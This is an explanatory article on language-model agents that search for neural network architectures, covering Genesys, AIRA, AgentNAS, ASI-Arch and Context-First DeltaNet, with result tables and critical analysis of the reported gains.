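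Keeping the accepted units saves many attempts. Suppose a design has ten units and the coder gets each one right half the time. If the coder writes the whole program at once, it gets everything right about once in 2^10 = 1,024 attempts. Writing one unit at a time takes about two attempts per unit, or 20 short attempts in all. Real failures are less regular, but in a test on 100 proposals the full system produced valid code for 92%, about 86 percentage points more than direct prompting.

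| Version of the designer | Valid designs | Average lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92% | 181 |
| Without the planner | 91% | 218 |
| Without the observer | 89% | 211 |
| Without unit-by-unit writing | 73% | 75 |
| Without the checking program | 30% | 167 |

Direct prompting was still the cheaper way to get valid code. By the paper's cost measure, an average direct attempt cost 0.3 and an average full attempt cost 15.0, or about 5 and 16 respectively per valid design. But the direct designs averaged only 49 lines and were often trivial, such as basic convolutional networks.

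Removing the observer barely changed the share of valid designs, but the automatic checks that determine validity don't test whether the code does what the proposal describes. Judging that was part of the observer's job. A design like QuadNodeMinMax, whose description didn't match its code, could pass every automatic check except possibly the one for unused weights. It might pass that one too, depending on how the check works, because the idle matrices enter the calculation before they cancel out.

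Verifier agents train the designs on what Cheng and colleagues call a ladder of scales. At the bottom, the plan allows 1,000 models with 14 million weights, each trained on 0.7 billion tokens. At the top, it allows five models with 350 million weights, each trained on 50 billion tokens. If compute is estimated as weights times tokens, one run at the top takes about as much as 1,800 at the bottom, so the thousand smallest runs together take less than one of the five largest. But a design that only becomes good when it is large will never advance beyond the smallest scale.

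The agents decide what to work on by sorting designs by fitness (average benchmark accuracy) and confidence (the number of sizes at which a design has been tested). Designers mostly build on designs that are good and well tested. Verifiers mostly take good designs that need more testing and train them at the next size.

Genesys produced 1,162 new designs and trained 1,062 of them. Over the first 300 designs, the average fitness of the population rose by 4.10 points. It rose by 3.37 when the system had no access to the research literature, by 2.20 when it had no test results to guide the choice of parents, and by only 0.01 when every design had to start from the five human ones, with no record of what the search had learned. Building on earlier discoveries therefore mattered most. Test results mattered more in longer runs. After 500 designs, the full system had gained 5.87 points, and the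 version without test results had gained only 1.69.

These figures measure progress within the search. The results were much closer when Cheng and colleagues scaled their five best designs to 350 million weights and compared them with five human designs on nine benchmarks.

| Model | Designer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Geogate | Genesys | 61.81 |
| GPT | people | 61.78 |
| Mamba2 | people | 61.45 |
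| RWKV | people | 61.14 |
| HMamba | Genesys | 60.61 |
| HippoVQ | Genesys | 59.80 |
| RetNet | people | 59.78 |
| TTT | people | 59.71 |
| SRN | Genesys | 59.57 |
| VQH | Genesys | 59.05 |

Geogate's average score is 0.03 points higher than GPT's, but one of the nine benchmarks, WNLI, has only 71 questions, so a single extra correct answer there would raise a model's average by 0.16 points. The five discovered designs average 60.2 and the human designs 60.8. Cheng and colleagues emphasise that discovered designs had the top score on six of the nine benchmarks, but five designs share those six wins, and two equally good groups of five would each be expected to win four or five. The results clearly show that Genesys can write working language models about as good as GPT and Mamba2 at this size, but not that it can write better ones.

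The tree shows readers which unit changed between parent and child, and Cheng and colleagues also published the proposals, reviews and code. Knowing which unit changed does not explain what the new unit does. They describe Geogate as a Transformer variant whose new attention unit aims to correct "certain positional biases", a description adapted from text the agents wrote. They leave the question of whether people can understand the designs to future work.

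### Free code

In AIRA-Design, the second system in the paper by Pepe and colleagues, the language model can go beyond known blocks and write new code. ASI-Arch, which Xu and colleagues used to run 1,773 experiments on linear attention, also has a language model write new code.

Pepe and colleagues gave 20 agents two kinds of work, one of which was to write new attention mechanisms for the Long Range Arena, a set of tests with inputs thousands of tokens long. The best agent-written designs were competitive but still worse than human ones, coming within 2.3% of the best human result on matching documents and within 2.6% on classifying texts. These tests train a network directly on each labelled task, so a good score is weak evidence of how the same mechanism would do in pretraining.

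The other job was autoresearch, a task published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent gets a working program that trains a small language model on a single graphics processor. It edits the program, trains the model for exactly five minutes, checks the score and edits again. It may change the architecture, the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights), the batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments) or anything else in the program.

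The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits a file compressor would need for each byte of new text if it used the model's predictions. Lower scores are better. Perplexity would be a poor measure because it depends on how a model cuts text into tokens. For example, two models that score 0.968 bits per byte predict the text equally well, but if one's tokens average four bytes and the other's average five, their perplexities are about 15 and 29.

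The agent Greedy Opus 4.5, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, reached a score of 0.968, where lower is better, and beat the best score published until then. The score is for a complete training program, so edits to the optimiser or the batch size count as much as edits to the architecture. Pepe and colleagues describe the goal as "high-performing training scripts". To credit any of the gain to a new architecture, someone would have to undo the edits one at a time and train again.

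The time limit also affects which edits improve the score. A smaller model trains on more text in five minutes, so shrinking the model can improve the score even if the larger one would have been better after an hour. An edit that only makes the program run faster on that particular chip helps in the same way. Both kinds of edit improve results on Karpathy's task, but neither is necessarily a better design for language models in general.

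Designs written as free code are also the hardest to reproduce when researchers don't publish the code. Scripps AI Enablement's *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)*, a catalogue entry on the two systems, lists their code as not released. An engineer could rebuild an AIRAformer from its list of layers and their sizes, but couldn't rebuild a new attention mechanism from just its name and score.

### A search space written by a language model

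A language model has the most freedom when it can write any code, but each proposal usually changes several things at once, and no one tests the combinations systematically. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes AgentNAS, a system in which a language model writes the search space and a conventional algorithm searches it.

The language model first designs up to 160 complete networks, each with its own training settings, and reads the results after every round. The best network becomes the seed. The language model marks up to 20 places in the seed as slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. Most slots hold a whole stage of the network. Others sit between stages and do nothing unless the search fills them, for example with an extra normalisation. Jeong and colleagues found that a slot for every operation would have made the space far too large,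 with up to about 10^90 designs. The system's maximum of 20 slots with eight alternatives each gives 8^20 designs, or about 10^18.

An evolutionary algorithm then tries up to 160 more designs, each using a different choice of alternatives. This step needs no language model because all the code already exists.

Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS on 17 tasks, including image classification, heart recordings and fluid flow. None involved pretraining a language model, and each candidate had to fit on one older graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory. The full system beat the best published result on 11 of the 17 tasks. The seed alone did so on 10, so the conventional search added one win, on the heart recordings. The search improved on the seed in 15 tasks, though often only slightly. The largest gain was on photographs projected onto a sphere, where the error fell from 45.08% to 38.71%.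 These are single runs, so the smallest improvements may be luck.

Further tests on six of the tasks showed why the split helps. The language model improved its designs quickly and then stopped making progress, and switching to the evolutionary search at that point improved them more. Jeong and colleagues also separated the effect of the architecture from that of the training settings, and found that most of the improvement came from the architecture. All five language models they tried could design a good seed, but the weaker ones sometimes failed to write a usable set of slots.

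The winning design for the sphere task is easy to compare with its seed. The search replaced the modules in the third and fourth stages, and it added a normalisation and a different activation function (the simple nonlinear step between layers) in the early stages. An engineer can revert any one of these changes and retrain the network to see how much accuracy it loses.

### What a person can undo

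Researchers usually measure how a component affects a network's score with an ablation, in which they remove or replace the component, retrain the network, and compare the scores. The difficulty of an ablation depends on how the system wrote the design.

| Form of the design | Systems | Smallest change the search makes | What a person can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of known blocks | Composer, AIRA-Compose | A different block in one layer | Any single layer |
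| Seed with slots | AgentNAS | A different module in one slot | Any single slot |
| Tree of units | Genesys | A new unit, often dozens of lines | A whole unit |
| Free code | AIRA-Design | Any edit to the program | Whatever the person can separate by hand |

In a 32-layer sequence, a person can swap each layer in turn and learn from 32 training runs which positions matter. In a Genesys design, putting the parent's unit back shows whether the new unit helped, but the unit may contain a gate, a normalisation and a convolution, and the test does not show which of them was responsible. Someone has to read the code and decide how to divide it into parts to find out. With free code, they may have to do this for the entire program.

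## What did ASI-Arch do, and what did it report?

In ASI-Arch, the language model can write any code, but only for the layer that moves information between tokens. Xu and colleagues, at the GAIR lab in Shanghai, started the system from DeltaNet and ran 1,773 experiments. They kept the network's width, number of layers, training text and training settings fixed during the search. The scores are therefore better evidence about architecture than those from Karpathy's five-minute task, where an agent can also raise its score by changing the optimiser or the batch size.

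For a text of n tokens, the new layer's computation may grow no faster than n log n, which excludes ordinary attention. The layer has to process the text in chunks, so that a graphics processor can handle many tokens at once, and it may not use later tokens when processing earlier ones. It also has to keep the name DeltaNet to fit the surrounding program, so the programs all use that name even when little of the original DeltaNet is left.

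### One cycle of the search

In each cycle, a Researcher agent writes a design, an Engineer agent trains it, and an Analyzer agent reports on the result. A shared database stores the records.

The Researcher begins by reading the records of five earlier experiments. One is the parent, whose code the Researcher will alter. The system draws the parent from the ten designs with the highest fitness, and draws the other four, which serve as references, from ranks 11 to 50. Each record contains the code, the rationale, the scores, the Analyzer's report and a few notes from the research literature.

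The notes come from a store of about 150 entries, which a language model extracted from about 100 papers on linear attention and related subjects. Each entry describes a problem, an algorithm that addresses it, and how the improvement would appear in benchmark scores. For example, the expected improvement in an entry on long-range memory might be a better score on LAMBADA, a test in which the model completes a passage using its context. After each experiment, the system compares the Analyzer's summary of the design's weaknesses with all the entries and attaches the three closest matches to the record. A design that does badly on LAMBADA is likely to pick up notes about long-range memory, and the system will read them when it builds on that design later.

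The Researcher, which runs on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, then writes the complete code for a new layer. It is instructed to make "significant architectural modifications, not just tweaks" and to write the code before the rationale.

Two checks come before training. In the novelty check, a search program finds earlier rationales with similar wording, and GPT-4.1 decides whether the new one repeats them. If it does, the Researcher gets a different set of instructions that suggest borrowing from fields such as thermodynamics, neuroscience or control theory. The check compares rationales, not programs, so the same computation can pass twice if the two rationales differ enough.

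In the sanity check, o3 reads the code for rule violations and fixes them with as few edits as possible. The most damaging violation is a leak of later tokens. At position 10, the network must predict token 11. If the layer can see token 11, the network learns to copy it. The network then scores very well in training but is useless for writing text, where token 11 doesn't exist yet. o3 has instructions to be strict about such errors but lenient about unusual ideas.

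The Engineer trains the network. If the program crashes or runs too slowly, a debugging agent reads the end of the error log, makes a small repair and restarts training. EvoPrompting discarded programs that failed to train, whereas ASI-Arch can fix a mistake in handling array shapes and keep the good idea behind the program. But three agents may have edited the code before a design is scored, and the rationale was written before two of them made their edits.

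The Analyzer, also running on o3, therefore has to compare the code with the rationale as well as interpret the scores. It reads the results of the design's parent and siblings too. Xu and colleagues intended this as a substitute for ablation that takes less compute. Close relatives share most of their structure, so a difference in score should come from the part that changed. But a parent and child in this search can differ in several ways at once, so the Analyzer's account of which change mattered is a hypothesis, and the next Researcher reads it as part of the evidence.

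Many such cycles run in parallel and share one database. Xu and colleagues did not update the pool of possible parents during the first 200 experiments, so that the search would explore many directions before refining an early success. They then updated the pool, which held the top 50 designs, after every 50 new designs.

### The fitness score

Three scores of equal weight decide which designs become parents:

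fitness = ⅓ [ σ(Δ_loss) + σ(Δ_benchmark) + judge ]

Δ_loss is the improvement over DeltaNet in training loss, Δ_benchmark is the improvement in benchmark accuracy, and the last term is a language model's score for the design. The function σ is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It is steep around zero and almost flat far from it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% improvement counts as x = 1 and that the judge's mark out of ten is divided by ten. A design that matches DeltaNet gets σ(0) = 0.5 on each measurement. Cutting the loss to 1% below DeltaNet's raises the loss term to 0.73, but going from 5% below to 6% below raises it only from 0.993 to 0.998. Small improvements near the baseline therefore change the score noticeably, which is useful because linear-attention designs tend to score within a few per cent of each other. Each term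 is also capped, so no single measurement can dominate the total. Xu and colleagues present this cap as a protection against designs that improve one measurement at the expense of everything else.

Under the formula, the system discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, which is taken as a sign that the network can see later tokens. This rule catches large leaks that the sanity check missed, but a design with a small leak could still pass and would look like a good one.

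The judge considers a design's complexity, efficiency and novelty along with its measured results. Xu and colleagues set its scale by giving DeltaNet a 5 and Gated DeltaNet a 10. Ten is also the highest score, so the judge cannot score a design above Gated DeltaNet, even if it rates the design much better. In the search's own setting, the training losses of these two examples differed by less than 0.2% (4.575 against 4.568).

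The sigmoid also makes the judge more important as the search goes on. On the illustrative scales above, going from 5% to 6% better in loss adds 0.0014 to fitness, while one more mark from the judge adds 0.033, over twenty times as much. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, describes this shift as intended, with benchmarks guiding the early search and subjective refinement becoming the main influence later. It also reports that 78% of the strong designs from the second half of the search built on designs from before round 900. The average loss and accuracy of the top 50 designs kept improving after their fitness levelled off.

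### From 1,773 designs to five

During the search, the system trained small models, with about 20 million weights, on one billion tokens each. To save time, it tested them on only 500 questions per benchmark. Xu and colleagues reported in the paper's first version, from July 2025, that this stage took about 10,000 hours of processor time, or under six hours per design.

Of the 1,773 designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks. This filter was not strict, since about three in four designs passed it. Some of the benchmarks were also far too hard for models of this size. On LAMBADA, for example, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet each answered one question in 500 correctly.

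Xu and colleagues then removed designs that were too complicated or had too many weights, rebuilt about 150 of the others with 340 million weights, and trained each on another billion tokens. They reported 105 of these as state of the art, which Xu, Mi and colleagues define as surpassing DeltaNet in this second test. This is a modest standard, because DeltaNet was not the strongest human design available and a billion tokens is a short training run for a model of that size.

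The published list of successful designs, which had 106 entries in the first version, includes at least one that should have failed the first filter. With 20 million weights, SpectralContextMixer had a training loss of 5.15, much worse than DeltaNet's 4.57, but the list prints the difference with a minus sign, as if it were an improvement. With 340 million weights, the same design did beat both DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet.

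These comparisons also depend on the number of weights, because a larger network usually predicts better whatever its design. In the first version, Xu and colleagues reported that most designs had between 400 and 600 million weights, with no upward trend during the search, and concluded that the system was not improving its scores by making networks bigger. That range cannot describe the models the search actually trained, which had 20 million weights. If it describes the same designs at the setting where DeltaNet has 340 million, most of them were larger than this baseline from early on, and their size could explain some of their advantage over it even though they did not grow during the search.

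For the last stage, Xu and colleagues chose five designs, rebuilt them with 1.3 billion weights and trained them on 15 billion tokens. In the first version of their paper, they described the five as top-performing, while Xu, Mi and colleagues describe them as representative and spanning diverse design philosophies. The second description fits the scores better, because after the 340-million-weight test at least nine other designs on the published list had a higher average accuracy than FusionGatedFIRNet, the eventual winner.

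### The five finalists

All five finalists send the input through several parallel paths and use a router to mix the results. The paths typically include a direct copy of the input, convolutions over shorter and longer stretches of text, and DeltaNet's memory, which is updated by the delta rule. Each layer does this in several heads, which run in parallel and have the same structure but different weights.

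The designs differ mainly in how the router works, and several address the same problem, which Xu and colleagues call gate collapse. If a router gives one path a share of 0.98 early in training, the other paths contribute almost nothing to the output, so training barely adjusts them. They stay bad, so training doesn't lead the router to use them later.

- **PathGateFusionNet** routes in two steps. It first divides the signal between the direct copy and everything else, then divides the second share among the short-range, long-range and delta-rule paths. If the first step gives 0.7 to everything else and the second gives half of that to the delta rule, the delta rule's final share is 0.35. A small connection that is always on keeps training stable.
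- **ContentSharpRouter** looks at the token and at statistics of the paths' outputs, and each head learns how decisive to be. It does so through a temperature, a number that divides the router's scores before the softmax. Scores of 2 and 1 become shares of 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but 0.98 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.25.
- **FusionGatedFIRNet** gives each path an independent gate, so the layer can open its local and long-range paths fully at the same time. It also adds a learned fading factor for each head's delta-rule memory. FIR stands for "finite impulse response", an engineer's term for a filter such as a convolution over a fixed number of past tokens.
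- **HierGateNet** also routes in two steps, but guarantees every path a minimum share. The network learns these minimums and adapts them to the context, so the delta-rule path can never shut down completely.
- **AdaMultiPathGateNet** adds up three scores for each path, one for the whole layer, one for the head and one for the token, which allows it to control every path at every token. It prevents collapse with a small fixed minimum and with a penalty during training on shares that are too uneven.

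The parts themselves all come from earlier human designs, and the new work is in the arrangement and control of the paths.

### The headline result

Xu and colleagues compared the finalists with DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2 on 14 accuracy benchmarks. The search had used eight of these in its fitness score but had not used the other six. The paper also reports perplexity on Wikipedia text.

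| Model | Designer | Perplexity | Eight benchmarks used in the search | Six new benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FusionGatedFIRNet | ASI-Arch | 15.77 | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| HierGateNet | ASI-Arch | 16.65 | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |
| ContentSharpRouter | ASI-Arch | 16.05 | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 |
| PathGateFusionNet | ASI-Arch | 16.18 | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 |
| Mamba2 | people | 16.66 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
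| AdaMultiPathGateNet | ASI-Arch | 16.26 | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |
| DeltaNet | people | 17.00 | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | people | 16.84 | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |

FusionGatedFIRNet has the highest average accuracy, 0.97 points above DeltaNet and 0.63 above Mamba2. It also has the lowest perplexity, about 7% below DeltaNet's. All five finalists beat DeltaNet overall, and four of them beat Mamba2. The accuracy differences are small, and how much they mean depends on how they compare with the variation between random seeds.

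According to the abstract, the best design, FusionGatedFIRNet, improves on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 does. The gains are 0.97 and 0.34 points, a ratio of about 2.9. But the ratio depends heavily on the baseline. Measured from Gated DeltaNet, the gains are 1.55 and 0.92 points, a ratio of 1.7. Mamba2 is also an odd comparison for progress on DeltaNet, because it isn't a revision of DeltaNet and has no delta rule. Gated DeltaNet is a revision of DeltaNet, but it scored lower than DeltaNet in this test.

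FusionGatedFIRNet leads DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the eight benchmarks that guided the search, but by only 0.25 on the six new ones. Such a drop would be expected if the search had partly fitted its designs to its own tests. PathGateFusionNet also drops, from 0.86 points ahead of DeltaNet on the old benchmarks to 0.11 behind on the new ones. The pattern is weaker or absent in the other three finalists. ContentSharpRouter's lead falls from 0.68 to 0.45 and HierGateNet's from 0.83 to 0.66, while AdaMultiPathGateNet is ahead of DeltaNet only on the new benchmarks. The highest scores that Xu, Mi and colleagues report, 57.28 on the old benchmarks and 45.40 on the new ones, belong to two different designs.

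### Two versions of one paper

The paper first appeared in July 2025 as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, with Yixiu Liu as first author. Its abstract called ASI-Arch the first demonstration of "Artificial Superintelligence for AI research". It compared the discovered designs to Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match. No expert had expected the move, and it turned out to be strong. The abstract also announced the first "scaling law for scientific discovery", under which more computing power yields more architectural breakthroughs.

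The October 2026 version has a new title and lists Weixian Xu as first author. Its abstract no longer mentions superintelligence, Move 37 or the scaling law. It describes a system that runs a closed loop of research, experiment and analysis, and outlines a study of how each part contributes. Some of the numbers also changed.

| | July 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tried with 20 million weights | 1,773 | 1,773 |
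| Designs that passed the first filter | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Designs retested with 340 million weights | about 400 | about 150 |
| Designs reported as state of the art | 106 | 105 |
| Size of the finalists | 340 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
| Best finalist | PathGateFusionNet | FusionGatedFIRNet |
| Its lead over DeltaNet | 1.97 points | 0.97 points |
| Its lead over Mamba2 | 0.67 points | 0.63 points |

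The same five finalists appear in both versions, but in a different order. PathGateFusionNet came first among the smaller models, with an average score of 48.51 on eight benchmarks, and fourth among the larger ones. FusionGatedFIRNet rose from third to first.

The best design's lead over DeltaNet halved between the versions, but the ratio of that lead to Mamba2's is larger in the new abstract than the old figures would have given. In 2025, Mamba2 was 1.30 points above DeltaNet, and the best design's lead was only about one and a half times that. In the later runs, Mamba2's lead shrank to 0.34 points, which raised the ratio sharply. The best design's lead over Mamba2 hardly changed, so it is the more stable summary.

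The scaling law is not evidence that discoveries become more important as computing power grows. If a fixed share of a system's attempts beat a fixed baseline, twice as many attempts will produce about twice as many successes. Random search would produce the same relation, with a lower rate of success.

Both versions describe the research as autonomous. This is accurate for the inner loop, where agents propose, code, debug and interpret the designs, but people built that loop, chose DeltaNet as the starting point, wrote the fitness formula and picked the finalists. On a project page, *ASI-Arch*, Weixian Xu reports designing the pipeline and running most of the experiments on models with 20 million weights, and credits other team members with the training framework and the database.

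### The same result in ASI-Evolve

In March 2026, between the two versions, Xu, Mi and colleagues published ASI-Evolve, a more general system that they applied to architecture, training data selection and reinforcement learning. The paper's architecture section reports 1,773 rounds, 105 successful designs and scores that match the table above to two decimal places. It is not a replication, because it describes the same experiment and shares many of the same authors.

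The two papers give different figures for how much text the models with 1.3 billion weights trained on. Xu and colleagues say 15 billion tokens, while Xu, Mi and colleagues say 100 billion. The scores fit the larger figure somewhat better, because the Gated DeltaNet in this comparison comes close to the one that Yang and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens. Its Wikipedia perplexity is 16.84 against 16.42, and its average accuracy is 55.09 against 55.32. Scores this close would be remarkable with less than a sixth of the training text. But differences in training data or in how the two teams set up their runs could also explain them, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

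Xu and colleagues had not removed any part of ASI-Arch to see what it contributed, because repeating the search would have taken too much computation. ASI-Evolve adds some evidence by reporting such tests on a problem that needs far less, placing 26 circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The store of knowledge from the literature helped the search improve faster at the start without limiting it later, while the rule for choosing which past designs to build on strongly affected long-run progress. With the language model GPT-5-mini, the full system matched the best known results in 17 rounds. But a computer can score a circle packing exactly and almost instantly, whereas an architecture search gets a noisy score after hours of training. The Analyzer's reports and the notes from the literature could matter more in an architecture search, or could mislead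 it.

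## How did a team of sixteen agents arrive at Context-First DeltaNet?

Liu and colleagues at UC Santa Barbara, Penn State and LinkedIn built a system in which sixteen agents propose changes to a linear-attention layer. The agents made 80 attempts, 63 of which produced a trained and scored network. Context-First DeltaNet, which adds a small second memory to an existing human design, scored highest. Unlike the ASI-Arch team, Liu and colleagues also reran their search with parts removed to see what each contributed, and published the results in October 2026.

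The search tried far fewer designs than ASI-Arch but used much more compute to train each one. Each network had about 150 million weights and was trained on around 13.5 billion tokens. If compute is measured as weights times tokens, each run took about a hundred times as much as one of ASI-Arch's small runs, and the 63 runs together took more than all 1,773 of ASI-Arch's.

### The starting design

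The agents started from a design by three NVIDIA researchers. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, had removed a restriction in the delta rule, where a single number β decides both how much of the old value to erase and how much of the new value to write. Gated DeltaNet-2 has a separate gate for each job. The erase gate b_t has one number for each entry of the key, and the write gate w_t has one for each entry of the value:

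S_t = S̄_t (I − (b_t ⊙ k_t) k_tᵀ) + (w_t ⊙ v_t) k_tᵀ, where S̄_t = S_{t-1} diag(α_t)

The factor α_t works as in GLA. Suppose again that the memory holds 2, the value 5 arrives under the same key, and nothing fades. With the erase gate at 1 and the write gate at 0, the memory ends at 0. The layer has deleted the old value without storing the new one, which is impossible with a single β.

With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, Gated DeltaNet-2 reached an average accuracy of 53.11, compared with 52.07 for Gated DeltaNet and 52.28 for Kimi Delta Attention, which has separate fading factors but a single β. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues replaced the erase gate's numbers with their average, accuracy fell to 52.45. When they did the same to the write gate instead, it fell to 52.79.

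### How the team worked

All the agents ran on GPT-6 Astra, which scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath math benchmark, according to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. They differed in what they read at the start and what they remembered. Each agent received a profile of one discipline, a document of 2,000 to 2,300 words with equations, typical mistakes and working habits. The profile on Bayesian filtering, for example, explains that an error of 10 is unremarkable if the predicted uncertainty is 100 but alarming if it is 0.1. Other disciplines included cache management, automata, streaming algorithms and continual learning, and only one profile was about linear attention.

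Each agent kept its own conversation and notebook across attempts. All the agents could also read a shared record of proposals, reviews and results. After every ten attempts, another agent summarized the lessons from that record.

Each agent had one turn in the first 16 attempts. After that, the system gave the next turn to the available agent with the highest value of

A_i = r̄_i + 0.25 √(ln N / N_i)

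Here r̄_i is the agent's average reward, N_i is the number of attempts it has made, and N is the team's total. An attempt's weight halves after 32 further attempts. The reward is the amount by which a design beat the best score known when the attempt began, or zero if it did not. Suppose N is 20. An agent with four attempts and an average reward of 0.10 gets a value of 0.10 + 0.22 = 0.32. An agent with one attempt and no reward gets 0.43, so it goes next. If it fails three more times, its value drops to about 0.22, below the first agent's.

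The chosen agent wrote a proposal with equations, a reason to expect an improvement, and a result that would count against the idea. Two reviewer agents then read it without knowing who had written it or what the other reviewer thought. One checked the mathematics and how much computation the design needed, and the other compared the idea with earlier work and with the team's own record. If the proposal passed, its author revised it and a separate agent wrote the code. A training step could take at most 1.2 times as long as a Gated DeltaNet-2 step. Every design also got the same total computation, so a layer that used more computation per token trained on fewer tokens.

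Finally, the system combined three measurements into one score, called utility:

U = ⅓ [ (L_0 − L)/s_L + (Q − Q_0)/s_Q + (R − R_0)/s_R ]

L is the prediction loss on two sets of text, Q is accuracy on eight common-sense benchmarks, and R is accuracy at retrieving an item hidden in a long text. The subscript 0 marks the scores of Gated DeltaNet-2, so its utility is zero. The scales s_L, s_Q and s_R stayed fixed throughout. Solving for them from the published utilities of three designs gives about 0.04 for s_L, 0.9 points for s_Q and 9 points for s_R.

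### Four contributions

The agent with the linear-attention profile made the first contribution, a context vector that sits beside the matrix memory and adds the same amount to every output. The idea built on *Parallax* (Zuo, Pai and colleagues, 2026), which treats attention as a regression that predicts the value for a new key from the keys and values so far. Ordinary linear attention makes this prediction with a slope but no intercept, so it must predict zero when the key is zero.

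Taxi fares show the difference an intercept makes. If a ride costs 3 plus 2 per kilometre, one kilometre costs 5 and four kilometres cost 11. A formula without an intercept has to charge 5 per kilometre to get the first fare right, so it gives 20 for the second. A formula with an intercept can store the fixed charge there and use the slope only for distance.

Zuo and colleagues derived the version that keeps the intercept, which they called Affine Linear Attention, as a limiting case of their own mechanism. Their main experiments tested the opposite step. In their framework, softmax attention is an intercept without a slope, and Parallax adds the slope. The agent thus had a published derivation to build on, but those experiments did not show that an intercept would help linear attention.

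A second agent added a learned origin μ, so that the matrix acts on each key's offset from μ. In the taxi example, counting distance from one kilometre instead of zero changes the constant from 3 to 5, the price of a one-kilometre ride. In the same way, μ determines what the context vector stands for.

Moving the origin also changes the length of the vectors that the matrix uses as addresses, which changes the size of each correction. A third agent, with a background in adaptive filtering, divided the correction by the squared length of the address. Without this division, the correction would be too large for long addresses and too small for short ones.

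In the next version, the layer corrected the matrix before the context vector. Perplexity improved, but common-sense accuracy and retrieval got worse. A fourth agent, whose profile covered predictive representations, read these results and reversed the order, which produced Context-First DeltaNet.

### The recurrence

The finished layer gives the matrix and the context vector m_t fixed shares of each correction, s² and c², which add up to one. It shifts and scales the key to get a write address, a_t = s(k_t − μ), and applies the erase gate to get a read address, e_t = b_t ⊙ a_t. It then takes four steps, in which b̄_t is the average of the erase gate:

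1. δ_t = w_t ⊙ v_t − (S̄_t e_t + c b̄_t m_{t-1})
2. m_t = m_{t-1} + (c/κ_t) δ_t
3. δ′_t = w_t ⊙ v_t − (S̄_t e_t + c b̄_t m_t)
4. S_t = S̄_t + (1/κ_t) δ′_t a_tᵀ

Step 1 computes the error of the joint prediction, step 2 corrects the context vector, step 3 computes the error that remains, and step 4 corrects the matrix. The divisor κ_t is the third agent's contribution. Liu and colleagues write it as 1 + s²(‖μ‖² − 2k_t · μ), which for keys of length one is the same as ‖a_t‖² + c². The output adds the two memories together:

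o_t = [ s S_t (q_t − μ) + c m_t ] / √d

Each head's keys and values have d = 128 entries, so the context vector adds 128 numbers to a matrix of 16,384. It never fades, although later corrections can change it.

A small example shows the effect of the order of the corrections. The values are single numbers, all gates are fully open, and there is no fading, shift of origin, or division by √d. The vector's share c² is 0.1 and the matrix's share is 0.9. Both memories are empty when the value 10 arrives, so the error is 10.

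If the layer corrects the vector first, this correction removes a tenth of the error of 10, and the vector now adds 1 to every answer. Correcting the matrix then removes nine tenths of the remaining 9, or 8.1. If the layer uses the same formulas in the opposite order, correcting the matrix removes 9, and correcting the vector removes a tenth of the remaining 1, or 0.1.

| Order of correction | From the vector | From the matrix | Answer for the same key | Answer for a key at right angles |
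|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Matrix first | 0.1 | 9 | 9.1 | 0.1 |
| Vector first | 1 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 1 |

The two sequential orders give the same answer for the key just stored, but their answers differ tenfold for a new key. The difference builds up when many values have something in common. After the layer stores ten keys at right angles to each other, all with the value 10, the vector adds 6.5 to every answer if the layer corrects the vector first, and only about 1 if it corrects the matrix first.

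Assuming fully open gates exaggerates the effect. With half-open gates, correcting the matrix first would reduce the vector's correction by a little under half instead of by nine tenths.

Putting the vector first costs the matrix much less. Liu and colleagues show that the remaining error is a scaled copy of the first one:

δ′_t = (1 − c² b̄_t / κ_t) δ_t

This lets the layer merge both corrections into one update and process many tokens in parallel. It also limits the effect of the correction order. The share c² starts at 1/128 and stays below 1/8, so the matrix's correction shrinks by less than 1% at the start of training and never by as much as 16%. The fourth agent's version therefore differs substantially from the matrix-first version, but only slightly from one that corrects both memories at once.

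### Results at two sizes

The comparison with Gated DeltaNet-2 tests the architecture, regardless of how anyone came up with the new layer. Both networks had the same surrounding parts, training data and computation. Liu and colleagues trained Gated DeltaNet on 15 billion tokens at the smaller size and 100 billion at the larger, and trained the other designs on as many tokens as the same computation allowed.

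| Weights | Model | Tokens (billions) | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, LAMBADA | Common sense | Hidden items | Real documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | Gated DeltaNet | 15.00 | 35.15 | 64.03 | 42.88 | 16.94 | not tested |
| 150 million | Kimi Delta Attention | 14.82 | 34.63 | 56.64 | 41.94 | 22.03 | not tested |
| 150 million | Gated DeltaNet-2 | 13.53 | 34.93 | 54.74 | 43.60 | 25.79 | not tested |
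| 150 million | Context-First DeltaNet | 13.53 | 33.84 | 52.33 | 43.29 | 29.76 | not tested |
| 1.3 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 100.00 | 16.27 | 12.04 | 53.73 | 54.99 | 33.17 |
| 1.3 billion | Kimi Delta Attention | 99.24 | 16.05 | 11.66 | 53.90 | 59.11 | 32.47 |
| 1.3 billion | Gated DeltaNet-2 | 87.18 | 16.05 | 11.22 | 52.65 | 66.86 | 32.52 |
| 1.3 billion | Context-First DeltaNet | 87.17 | 15.74 | 11.04 | 54.53 | 67.29 | 33.41 |

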